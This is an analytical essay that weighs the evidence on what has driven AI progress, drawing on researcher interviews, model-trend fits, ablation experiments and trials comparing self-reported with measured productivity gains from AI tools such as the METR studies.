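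The sizes of the estimates are more useful, mainly because they differ so much. The participants had all run experiments at leading companies, yet their estimates of how much faster experimental work would go without bugs ranged from 5% to five times. Their estimates of the speedup from better allocation of staff and chips ranged from 5% to a hundred times. Their projects may have been very different, but estimates this far apart can't narrow a forecast much. Forethought found all five participants through its authors' professional networks, and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress.

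### Leading companies and universities

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is the largest of these interview studies. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI), four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits. Field and colleagues found seven of the 25 by searching for papers with phrases such as "intelligence explosion" and eight through conference workshops, several of which were on self-improving AI or AI agents. They found the other ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Most of the interviewees had therefore already shown an interest in automated research, and sceptics who consider the subject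 silly were less likely to be invited and had less reason to accept.

The interviews were about the future, but interviewees also expressed different views of how AI research makes progress. Staff at frontier companies mostly saw a fairly clear path to automating it through gradual improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating what a PhD student does, and described AI researchers' work as something close to trial and error, largely a "humongous search" through settings and design choices. A PhD student put more weight on insight, replying, in effect, that nobody can recognise the most important ideas in advance.

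Participants on both sides agreed on some points. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished coming up with ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce plenty of both. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, and data in five.

People at frontier companies have an advantage as witnesses because they see unpublished results. One said that colleagues had watched several years of objections turn out to be wrong. But participants also gave reasons for the division between company and university researchers that are unrelated to the evidence. They said that companies need to impress investors and that company leaders encourage staff to discuss intelligence explosion scenarios. In universities, they said, criticism earns respect and talk of an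 intelligence explosion can make a researcher look like a crank.

People who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join the companies. Suppose that 50 of 100 new PhDs expect rapid progress, and that 40 of these believers and 10 of the 50 sceptics go to frontier companies. Believers will then make up 80% of the companies' new staff and 20% of those who stay in universities, even if nobody has learned anything from working in either place. Interviews with people who changed their minds after they moved would be better evidence than the difference between the groups. Field and colleagues report that the four former employees had mixed views, but don't give enough detail to make that comparison.

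Some of the counts are also rough. Field alone developed the categories for the interviews, so there is no measure of whether a second reader would have sorted the answers the same way. Claude, an AI model, helped classify people's positions for the charts comparing groups. The interviewers also brought up *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a year, before asking participants whether they expected an intelligence explosion.

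### How many independent witnesses?

Researchers put compute at or near the top of the drivers of progress in the AI Impacts studies of 2022 and 2023 and the CSET study of 2022. Most of Forethought's participants said the same about future progress. This agreement is stronger evidence if the respondents reached their views independently.

Few respondents could have watched a decade of progress. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent had spent only five years in the area of AI where they had worked longest. For the earlier years, they had to rely on colleagues, teachers and papers. Even veterans have never seen a decade with half as many researchers, so they can only infer the answer, as Ericsson and Simon warned about such questions.

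The inferences probably draw on the same material. Researchers attend the same conferences and read the same papers on scaling, and Field and colleagues' participants generally reported that people in their organisation thought as they did. Shared sources make a large sample less informative. If any two respondents' errors have a correlation of ρ, then n respondents are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

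independent ones. With 738 respondents and a modest correlation of 0.1, the result is about 10. With the 2,778 respondents of 2023 it is still about 10, because extra people who share the same errors add almost nothing. Nobody has measured ρ for these questions, so the number is only an illustration. But a large survey can be a precise measure of what researchers believe and still a poor measure of what caused progress. Grace and colleagues make a related point about their forecasts, where a larger sample narrowed the uncertainty about the average opinion but individual opinions didn't converge.

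Researchers may also overestimate how much they agree. In 2016 their predictions of when machines would outdo people at every task varied widely, but AI Impacts found that more than half thought they differed "not much" from the typical AI researcher. A respondent who reports a consensus in the field on compute may therefore be overstating it.

Questions about a person's own recent work avoid some of these problems. A researcher who abandoned a project last year for lack of data saw it happen, and other researchers who abandoned projects are describing separate events. CSET's survey answers about rejected and revised projects are therefore better evidence than its answers about the decade, though they cover only the obstacles people noticed. They show what held up a mostly academic group of US researchers in the two years before the summer of 2022. A forecaster interested in frontier companies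 would need answers to the same questions from people there, preferably people who could check their records.

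## Measuring the drivers from data and re-run experiments

Researchers' opinions about what drove progress probably draw on the same few papers, so even thousands of them are weak evidence about causes. Investigators can estimate the causes without asking anyone. Most models are published with their size, amount of training data, date and test score, and a statistician can look for how these are related. Experimenters can also retrain old designs alongside new ones and measure the difference.

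### Compute-equivalent gain

Both approaches measure a new method by its compute-equivalent gain, f(C). The new method needs only C/f(C) compute to match the old one's performance with compute C. Gundlach and colleagues distinguish this function from the single "multiplier" that most papers report, which is the function's value at one amount of compute.

In this invented example, the units of compute don't matter:

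| Target score | Compute with the old method, C | Compute with the new method | Gain, f(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 250 | 4 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 1,250 | 8 |

Researchers who tested the new method only at the smallest size would report a twofold gain. A developer who relied on that figure for a run a hundred times as large would underestimate the saving by a factor of four. If the gain were 2 in every row, the method would be scale-independent and one small test would be enough.

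### Fitting a trend to old models

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 400 language models, mostly from published papers, and had enough information to use about 231. For each one they knew the loss on a standard collection of text. They then looked for the constants that made this formula fit best:

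L = A/(N·e^(at))^α + B/(D·e^(bt))^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the amount of training text and t the date in years. The loss falls as N or D grows. The terms with t make each parameter and each word of training text count for more every year, so a model from 2022 behaves like a larger model from 2015. The growth rate of those terms is the estimate of algorithmic progress.

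By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, which compounds to a roughly 22,000-fold reduction from 2014 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues give the period as 2012 to 2023, but the original calculation starts in 2014. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive and found no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data.

The total also depends heavily on the halving time. In the published version, Ho and colleagues put the 90% interval at around 2 to 22 months. Halving every 22 months gives a total of 2^(108/22) ≈ 30, while halving every two months gives 2^54, or about 18 quadrillion. Ho and colleagues doubt the fast end of the range.

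Training compute grew about a million-fold in the same period. On a logarithmic scale, its share of the combined growth is

ln 1,000,000 / (ln 1,000,000 + ln 22,000) ≈ 58%

Ho and colleagues also compared pairs of models and attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement to more compute. The rest isn't purely algorithmic, because the formula accounts for the amount of training text but not its quality. If developers chose better text each year, the date terms would include the benefit.

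### Whitfill's objection

The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that some are ahead of others, and that developers choose how much compute and data to use based partly on how good their methods are.

Suppose a company with an unusually good method needs only a modest amount of data to beat its rivals, so it uses no more than that. Its model will do well with little data, which makes data look less valuable than it is. Since datasets grew over the years, too much of the improvement is then attributed to the date terms, and the estimate of algorithmic progress comes out too high. If the companies with the best methods also use the most data, the estimate comes out too low. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated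 at 93% when better methods went with less data and 16.5% when they went with more.

Whitfill has some evidence that the real estimate is too high. When experimenters vary the amount of text and keep the method fixed, they get a value of about 0.37 for β, the exponent on data. Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. Their rate of progress has β in the denominator, so the rate may be too high by a factor of 0.37/0.04 ≈ 9. Because the rate compounds, dividing it by nine reduces the total from 22,000 to

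22,000^(1/9) ≈ 3

A total of 3 is hard to believe, because the Transformer alone saved more than that even in Gundlach and colleagues' small experiments. Whitfill calls the ninefold correction a first pass, and it covers only the data half of the formula. Ho and colleagues had noticed the low exponent and attributed it to the scale of the models in their dataset.

Anson Ho has since conceded, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that the objection is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho still thinks progress is fast, because other estimates range from about 3-fold to 20-fold a year. One of these, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), partly avoids the problem Whitfill raised. It first estimates the value of compute from families of models that share the same algorithms and data, then compares developers. But most of these estimates draw on similar public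 data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Ho's own guess, which includes training after the main run, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

### Re-running the old methods

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and reverted one feature at a time:

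| Newer feature | Gain over the older version |
|---|---|
| SwiGLU in place of an older formula | 1.17 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| Rescaling before each block rather than after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW in place of a simpler optimizer | 1.67 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Less than 1.05 |

Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether such gains multiply. If they did, restoring four features together would have given a gain of 3.55, but the measured gain was 1.33. For the whole path from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, multiplying the separate effects predicted a gain of 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform far worse than it did in a Model T. Reverting one part of a modern system can therefore cause a larger loss than the gain the part brought when it was first added.

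They couldn't easily test three other advances at this size, so they took estimates from other papers. These were factors of about 2 for *mixture-of-experts* models (which use only part of the network for each word), 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into pieces. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives a total of about 76, roughly 1/290 of 22,000.

Most of the missing gain may come from scale-dependence. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and measured how far the loss stayed above its theoretical minimum. The remaining loss fell in proportion to C^−0.067 for the LSTM and C^−0.093 for the Transformer. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the gain gives

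f(C) ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

so the Transformer's advantage nearly doubles whenever the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. Reverting the newer features of the Transformer hardly changed its exponent, which suggests that their benefits stay about the same at every size.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the compute of large models in 2023. They also calculated the benefit of switching from Kaplan's rule for balancing model size and training text to Chinchilla's:

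| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and unmeasured improvements in data or many small inventions might explain the difference.

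The weak point is the extrapolation from small scaling experiments, in which the largest Transformer had about 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM about 20 million. Epoch AI objects that inferring frontier gains from runs this small means extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at one measured point fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also put much less effort into scaling LSTMs than Transformers, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The Chinchilla figure assumes that developers had been following Kaplan's rule, which is unclear for many models.

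The 88% share is more robust than the total, since the same two changes accounted for most of the gain in all the sensitivity tests. It may even understate how much of the gain depends on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the benefit of mixture-of-experts also grew with compute, whereas Gundlach and colleagues treated it as a constant factor of 2. The two studies' estimates differ, with one being a 7-fold gain and the other a 20-fold gain at a hundredth of the compute.

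### Why the rate depends on the baseline

Suppose a developer adopts the new method in the invented table at 50 units of compute, then raises compute fivefold every two years and changes nothing else. After four years the developer is using 1,250 units, and the gain over the old method has risen from 2 to 8. Algorithms have therefore improved by 41% a year when measured against the old method, but not when measured against the new one, which the developer was using throughout.

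Gundlach and colleagues get the same result with real designs. If developers had kept scaling up one modern mixture-of-experts Transformer, its efficiency relative to the LSTM would have grown by about 63% a year. Its efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer would have stayed at a factor of 2, a growth rate of zero. Both rates are correct because they use different baselines.

A forecaster who wants to know what researchers could achieve without more chips needs the rate of algorithmic progress at constant compute, measured against current methods. Ho and colleagues' trend combines new inventions with the benefit of old ones, which grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues think the algorithmic gain over the decade may have been only about 20-fold at 10^16 operations, which is tiny by current standards. Most of that gain came from replacing the LSTM, a step developers can't repeat.

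### How much came from data

None of these experiments varied the training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, did so by taking one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and combining them. They couldn't use loss to compare models trained on different text, so they used scores on ten fairly easy sets of questions. With 10^19 operations, better data gave a gain of 12.0 and better recipes a gain of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data's share is

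ln 12.0 / (ln 12.0 + ln 3.7) ≈ 66%

These gains also don't simply multiply together. Their product is 44, but the newest recipe with the newest data improved on the 2019 pair by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years.

The questions also favoured some kinds of text. One collection, the Pile, did much worse than an older one, probably because it contains a lot of code, patents and scientific papers, while the questions are mostly about ordinary web prose. Patel and Han also doubt that the result holds for large models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, but a large one may do better with more text of lower quality. They add that better recipes may have helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, which a comparison at small sizes can't detect.

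*Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives evidence that data still matters at a larger scale. Nvidia trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, using nearly 5,000 times the compute of Patel and Han's largest runs. Changing only the dataset raised the average score on ten tasks from 53.2 to 60.1, a larger effect than that of the paper's proposed change in network design. But the datasets date from about the same time, so the comparison shows how much the choice of data matters, not how much data has improved over the years.

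### Compute, shared technique and "secret sauce"

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) divided the credit differently in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They analyzed the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They converted each score p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and estimated how much of it depended on training compute, release date and developer, treating the remainder as specific to the model.

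A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, and release in the latest period rather than the earliest raised them by 0.69. Techniques that the whole field shared therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79) ≈ 7.5. Small developers would have needed about 60 times more compute to match the most efficient developers. Even within one company, models near the bottom of the efficiency range would have needed 41 times the compute to match those near the top.

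For the best models, compute mattered most. Mertens and colleagues compared Llama 2 70B, the top scorer of the first period, with GPT-4.5, the top scorer of the last, which used about 5,000 times as much compute:

| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 |
| Shared technique | +0.7 |
| Developer-specific technique | +0.3 |
| Model-specific factors | −1.3 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 |

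By this method, compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, and more than all of the improvement between these two models. The −1.3 calls for caution, because Llama 2 70B did better than the formula predicted and GPT-4.5 did somewhat worse, so the formula overestimates the difference between them. Compute may have less effect among top models. Mertens and colleagues found that, among the larger models from major developers, a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.47. At that rate, 5,000 times the compute would add about 1.7, or two-thirds of the improvement.

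The compute figures for large proprietary models are outsiders' estimates, though leaving those models out didn't change the main pattern. The sample begins five years after the Transformer appeared and excludes reasoning models such as o1, so it misses two of the most important changes in method. Whitfill's objection applies here too, because developers who improve their methods may also decide to buy more compute.

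A company's "secret sauce" can be something other than clever algorithms. Microsoft, which had one of the highest efficiency estimates, trained its Phi models partly on text written by larger AI models. A company that trains this way gets some of the benefit of the larger model's compute, which the usual compute count for the small model leaves out.

The same regression gives very different results for smaller models. Among major developers, the compute needed for a score of about 15% fell 50-fold, and shared and developer-specific techniques contributed about equally to the drop. So a researcher who says compute produced the best models and one who says better methods greatly reduced the compute needed for a given ability can both be right.

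### Many small improvements or a few large ones

In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that every leading company regularly finds ways to save compute: many that save a factor of about 1.2, some about 2, and a very few about 10. Amodei guessed that the combined saving is about fourfold a year. This description seems quite different from a history in which two changes account for 88% of the gain.

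The two descriptions are easier to reconcile if one counts improvements and the other weighs them by size. Five improvements of 1.2x each multiply to 2.5x, close to the 2.6x that Gundlach and colleagues found for everything except the Transformer and Chinchilla. Five of the seven improvements in that history are small, and together they account for about 11% of the total gain on a log scale. Someone who joined a company after 2018 would have seen mostly small improvements, while the company's growing compute made the Transformer more valuable every year.

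Amodei's total is harder to reconcile with the measurements. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post whose author admits to having no experience of training language models, suggests that some of the improvements are counted twice. Suppose a company's chips do useful arithmetic 60% of the time. The company buys more chips, and delays in connecting them cut the share to 40%. Engineers then raise it back to 60%, which makes training 1.5 times as efficient, and they may well remember this as an important advance. But an outsider sees only that the company has more chips running at the same 60%, and attributes the whole gain to compute. Amodei may also be including secret methods and better data, which Gundlach and colleagues didn't test.

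Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) fits the experiments better. Millidge wrote from experience in the field that few purely algorithmic improvements had made a massive difference and that better data had a much larger effect than most of them. Patel and Han's measurements a year later supported this, at least for small models. This is one of the few cases where a researcher's general claim about the source of the gain came before the experiment that tested it.

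### Measuring the gain without the search

A compute-equivalent gain compares two finished methods, so it doesn't measure how many others people tried. The ablations cover only changes that researchers kept, and the statistical fits cover only released models. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, Chinchilla's rule has a gain of 3.7, which would be the same whether DeepMind's researchers guessed the rule in advance or found it after hundreds of runs.

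Scale-dependence gives some indication of how much compute it takes to find better methods. If a method's advantage appears mainly in large runs, a small experiment may miss it, so researchers need a lot of compute to recognise it. The opposite mistake is also possible. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". The more often this happens, the more large runs a company needs to test its ideas, but none of these studies measured how often it happens.

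Patel and Han report a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in data look like ones automated researchers could find by testing one dataset after another. He may be right, but their experiment measured only the quality of the finished datasets, not the search that produced them. Checking his suggestion would require counting the filters and mixtures that the datasets' makers tried and rejected.

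## Self-reported AI speedups compared with measurements

Investigators have checked *self-reported uplift*, a worker's own estimate of how much AI tools raise their speed or the value of their work, more directly than any other kind of account, because they can allow the tools for some tasks, forbid them for others, and time both. Estimates of how long the makers of a dataset would have searched without their best idea are similar, but no experiment can check them.

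### The trial of early 2025

METR ran the best-known comparison of self-reported and measured AI speedups between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The projects typically had over a million lines of code. The developers listed tasks they needed to do anyway and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided, for each of 246 tasks, whether they could use AI. Afterwards the developers estimated how much AI had helped them.

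| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Prediction by economists | −39% |
| Prediction by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' own prediction | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them slower. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown, so even at the low end their estimate was 22 percentage points too favourable. The outside experts, who could earn money for an accurate prediction, were further off than the developers.

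The developers could generally tell long tasks from short ones, as their predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time the tasks took. But they did each task only once, either with or without AI, and never saw how long it would have taken the other way, so they had the problem that Ericsson and Simon identified.

METR also examined screen recordings of 74 tasks. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and checking the AI's output. Some said the work took less effort, which could explain why it seemed faster.

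The slowdown has since ended. The developers were using early-2025 models on large projects they knew well, with context the models lacked, and METR warned at the time that newcomers or people starting a small project might well be faster with AI. The gap between how much developers thought AI sped them up and its measured effect may have lasted longer than the slowdown, but METR's next trial couldn't determine whether it did.

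### The trial that developers avoided

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer AI tools, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones did more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up.

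The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged developers too.

In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts eight of them to nine hours each and the other two to one hour each. All ten tasks take 100 hours without AI and 74 with it, a saving of 26%. If the developer keeps the two tasks that AI speeds up most out of a trial, the measured saving will be only 10%.

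METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one, although only a minority of developers and tasks were missing. The recorded times were also unreliable, because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running and had trouble saying how long the first task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. The highest self-reports are the hardest to check, because the people who expect the most from AI are the least willing to give it up for an experiment.

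### Speed and value

Even a trial that times tasks perfectly measures only speed. People with faster tools also change what they work on, and the new work may not be worth much.

Suppose a researcher spends 40 hours a week on experiments that AI doesn't speed up at all. With AI, she spends four of those hours building a website for her project, which would have taken her 120 hours by hand. She has done a tenth of her week's work at 30 times the speed, so by one natural calculation her speed has risen by a factor of

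0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9

But she would never have spent 120 hours on a website. If the website is worth as much to her as eight hours of experiments, her week has produced the equivalent of 36 + 8 = 44 hours of her old work, so the value of her work has risen by a factor of 1.1. METR uses a similar website example to explain why people might report huge gains in speed without producing much more of value.

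Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, describe the general pattern with a model of someone who divides limited time among tasks:

gain on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ gain on new tasks

In the example, the three numbers are 1, 1.1 and 3.9. The first inequality holds because the researcher could have kept doing her old mix of tasks, so if she switches, the new mix must be worth at least as much. The second holds because she could have done a smaller amount of the new mix without AI. If that smaller amount had been worth more than her old work, she would already have been doing it.

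This argument assumes that people spend their time sensibly and that doing half as much of every task produces half the value. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, the philosopher Toby Ord criticised the assumptions about how value depends on the tasks done. Cunningham and Whitfill replied that these were simplifications and that their main conclusion holds under broader assumptions.

In April 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were clearly useful, but Anthropic had not assigned anyone to spend four years on them, so counting them as four years of engineering would exaggerate their value, perhaps by a lot.

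Gains also shrink when AI helps with only part of a job. METR (2026) considers an estimate that Claude cuts the time for the tasks people bring to it by 80%. Those tasks make up only about a tenth of all work, so the implied gain in output is around 17%. METR thinks even this is probably too high, because people tend to bring Claude the tasks it is good at. A METR researcher also estimated time savings from the records of seven colleagues' sessions with a coding agent, and these ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. METR (2026) treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the gain in productivity.

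### Asking 349 people about value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much AI increased the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much. Respondents therefore seem to have distinguished speed from value, though METR had expected a larger gap between the two.

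Their answers to the questions on value were less consistent with each other. According to the Financial Times' *Are we thinking about AI and productivity all wrong?*, one question asked how many months respondents would have needed, without AI, to match the value of last month's work. Another asked what fraction of their current value they could produce if AI tools became unavailable. Someone who answers "two months" to the first should answer "half" to the second. The two questions gave noticeably different results, so any such estimate depends partly on the wording, as it did in AI Impacts' surveys.

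The median respondent also estimated that the gain in value had been 1.3-fold a year earlier, in March 2025, and predicted that it would be 2.5-fold in March 2027. METR's first trial, which was under way in March 2025, measured a slowdown. This doesn't strictly contradict the 1.3-fold estimate, because the trial studied different people and measured time rather than value. But the apparent rise from 1.3-fold to 2-fold is still weak evidence, because the respondents were recalling a judgement about something they couldn't observe even at the time.

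METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have corrected for the overconfidence that METR found in 2025, they may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with the work they do. METR weakly favours the first explanation, but knowing about a bias can lower people's answers without making them more accurate.

The most direct check covered the seven people who gave an answer of at least 10-fold to two or more of the questions about value. METR could see public output from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. It doubted two more because their claims didn't match what it knew of AI agents' abilities. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. It couldn't judge the other two. People who give the highest answers on a survey are more likely than others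 to have exaggerated, so these cases are weak evidence about the typical respondent.

The sample is also far from random. METR found people through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its staff's own contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

### What Anthropic's staff reported

The disputed forecasts are mostly about a few leading companies, where outsiders can't run trials. Two of these companies have published figures about themselves.

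Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive as a result. For the previous year, they recalled using it in 28% of their work, with a 20% productivity gain. Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged 67% more *pull requests* (proposed code changes) per day after adopting its coding agent, which it says roughly agrees with the survey.

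The agreement is weaker than it looks. Staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude, or about 16% of all their work (0.59 × 0.27), would not have been done otherwise. Some of this extra work was exploratory research, but some was convenient tools and minor repairs. Such work increases the number of pull requests and makes staff feel productive, even when it adds little value. Anthropic acknowledges that productivity is difficult to measure and that staff may have misjudged the time they saved.

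Anthropic also responded to METR's trial, reporting that its staff said they avoided giving Claude the kinds of task that had slowed METR's developers, such as those requiring unwritten knowledge of a large codebase. Choosing tasks well could produce a real gain that METR's trial missed, but it could not explain why METR's developers were wrong about their own speed. Anthropic had no measured times to compare with its staff's estimates.

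By March 2026 the estimates were much higher. In a poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Anthropic's newest model as without any AI. The question was about the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded some of the websites and minor repairs. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower but found the overall claim plausible.

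Anthropic's most quoted figure is that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere, the same article gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025. Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because the figure measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to convert the code figure into a gain for researchers. If they spent half of their time coding before AI, a standard economic formula gives

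8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

and METR (2026) reports that related formulas give between 2.3 and 2.9. The choice of formula matters less than whether eight times as much code is really eight times as much work. AI models may write longer code for the same job. If half of the new code is padding, the real increase is fourfold and the result falls to 4^0.5 = 2. If three-quarters is padding, it falls to 1.4. Kwa suggests that Anthropic could settle some of this with its internal data.

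### Experiments and chips at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) relies more on computer records than on opinions. By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 worth of AI agents a day at customer prices, and those at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000 worth. For each eight-hour day of human work, agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 such days. Emberson analyses the growth of this usage for Epoch AI in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

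These figures reliably measure how much agents run, but not how much useful research they produce. An agent that spends all night on a useless idea adds as much to the total as one that finds a bug. In the preceding six months, agents had also needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

The number of experiments is closer to a measure of research. In August, experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since OpenAI began tracking them in January 2025. Fortune (2026) reports this as experiments per researcher, but the figure excludes people who ran no experiments. More importantly, OpenAI notes that its available compute grew significantly over the same period.

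Suppose a team ran 100 experiments a month last year and runs 200 this year, with twice as many chips. Agents may have made the extra experiments possible by writing code that the staff had no time to write. Or the staff may already have had more ideas than they had chips to test, in which case the new chips would have doubled the number without any agents. The count is the same in both cases, and OpenAI published no breakdown that separates the effect of agents from that of chips. It expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures of activity.

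Extra chips are a less likely explanation for another of its figures, a drop in the number of questions researchers posted to an internal channel for technical help. As far as OpenAI knows, they didn't take those questions to another channel staffed by people. One team stopped holding help sessions. The agents had apparently taken over a real part of the work, although nobody has measured how much time that saved.

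### More code, slower work

If more activity led to proportionally more output, none of this would matter much, but METR's first trial shows how far the two can diverge. When developers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code relative to the predicted length of the task. They also took 19% longer, so their output of code per hour rose by roughly

1.47 / 1.19 ≈ 1.24

or 24%. A company that tracked only lines of code would have concluded that AI had made these developers about a quarter more productive. The developers themselves believed something very similar. The two sources would have appeared to confirm each other, while the tasks were taking longer. Some of the extra code may have made the work better, but METR found the quality broadly similar.

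This kind of agreement is common in studies of programmers. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82% of respondents said that AI tools had raised their productivity, and logs showed that the number of characters typed was growing much faster among AI users than among non-users. But neither the survey nor the logs measured finished work. Epoch AI makes the related point that estimates of time saved, based on how long AI-written code would have taken by hand, overstate the gain in productivity because nobody would have written some of that code without AI.

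### Can the gap serve as a correction factor?

A forecaster who has only self-reports might be tempted to correct them by the error that METR measured in 2025. The first difficulty is that one trial doesn't determine what kind of correction to make. The developers thought they had saved 20% of their time and had really lost 19%, a gap of 39 percentage points. The gap can also be written as a ratio, since tasks took 1.19/0.80 ≈ 1.49 times as long as the developers believed. The two versions agree for METR's developers but not for anyone who claims a larger gain:

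| Claim, treated as a gain in speed | After subtracting 39 points of time saved | After dividing by 1.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (Anthropic, August 2025) | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| 3-fold (METR's survey, 2026) | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 4-fold (Anthropic, March 2026) | 1.6 | 2.7 |

The trial's uncertainty widens this further. A slowdown of 2% to 39% would give a ratio of 1.28 to 1.74, which would reduce a 4-fold claim to between 2.3 and 3.1.

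The best argument for some correction is that everyone in these surveys has to make the same kind of judgement, comparing work they did with work they didn't do. Better tools don't make the work they didn't do any easier to assess. The experts who predicted the trial's result also erred in the same direction, so the mistake wasn't limited to the 16 programmers. In *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of productivity claims, the highest figures came from workers and vendors and the lowest from independent measurements, with a gap of about 70 percentage points.

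But most of those figures come from different people. Most surveys of the kind of workers AI companies employ are from 2025 or later, while most of the relevant experiments are from 2024 or earlier, when the tools were much weaker, so some of the difference reflects real improvement in the tools. Gains also tend to be larger for inexperienced programmers and new projects. The review *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* adds that some surveys word their questions so positively that respondents whom AI had slowed down could only disagree, the same answer they would give if it had no effect. As far as METR knows, its early 2025 trial is the only study to compare reported and measured gains for the same people on the same measure.

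The error may also change. A developer can easily mistake a 19% loss for a 20% gain, but someone who finishes a week's work in an afternoon is unlikely to be wrong about having sped up. But larger gains probably come with larger changes in the mix of tasks, which makes the new work harder to compare with the old. METR's result is also now so well known that some respondents, like METR's own staff, may already have lowered their answers, so lowering them again would correct for the same error twice.

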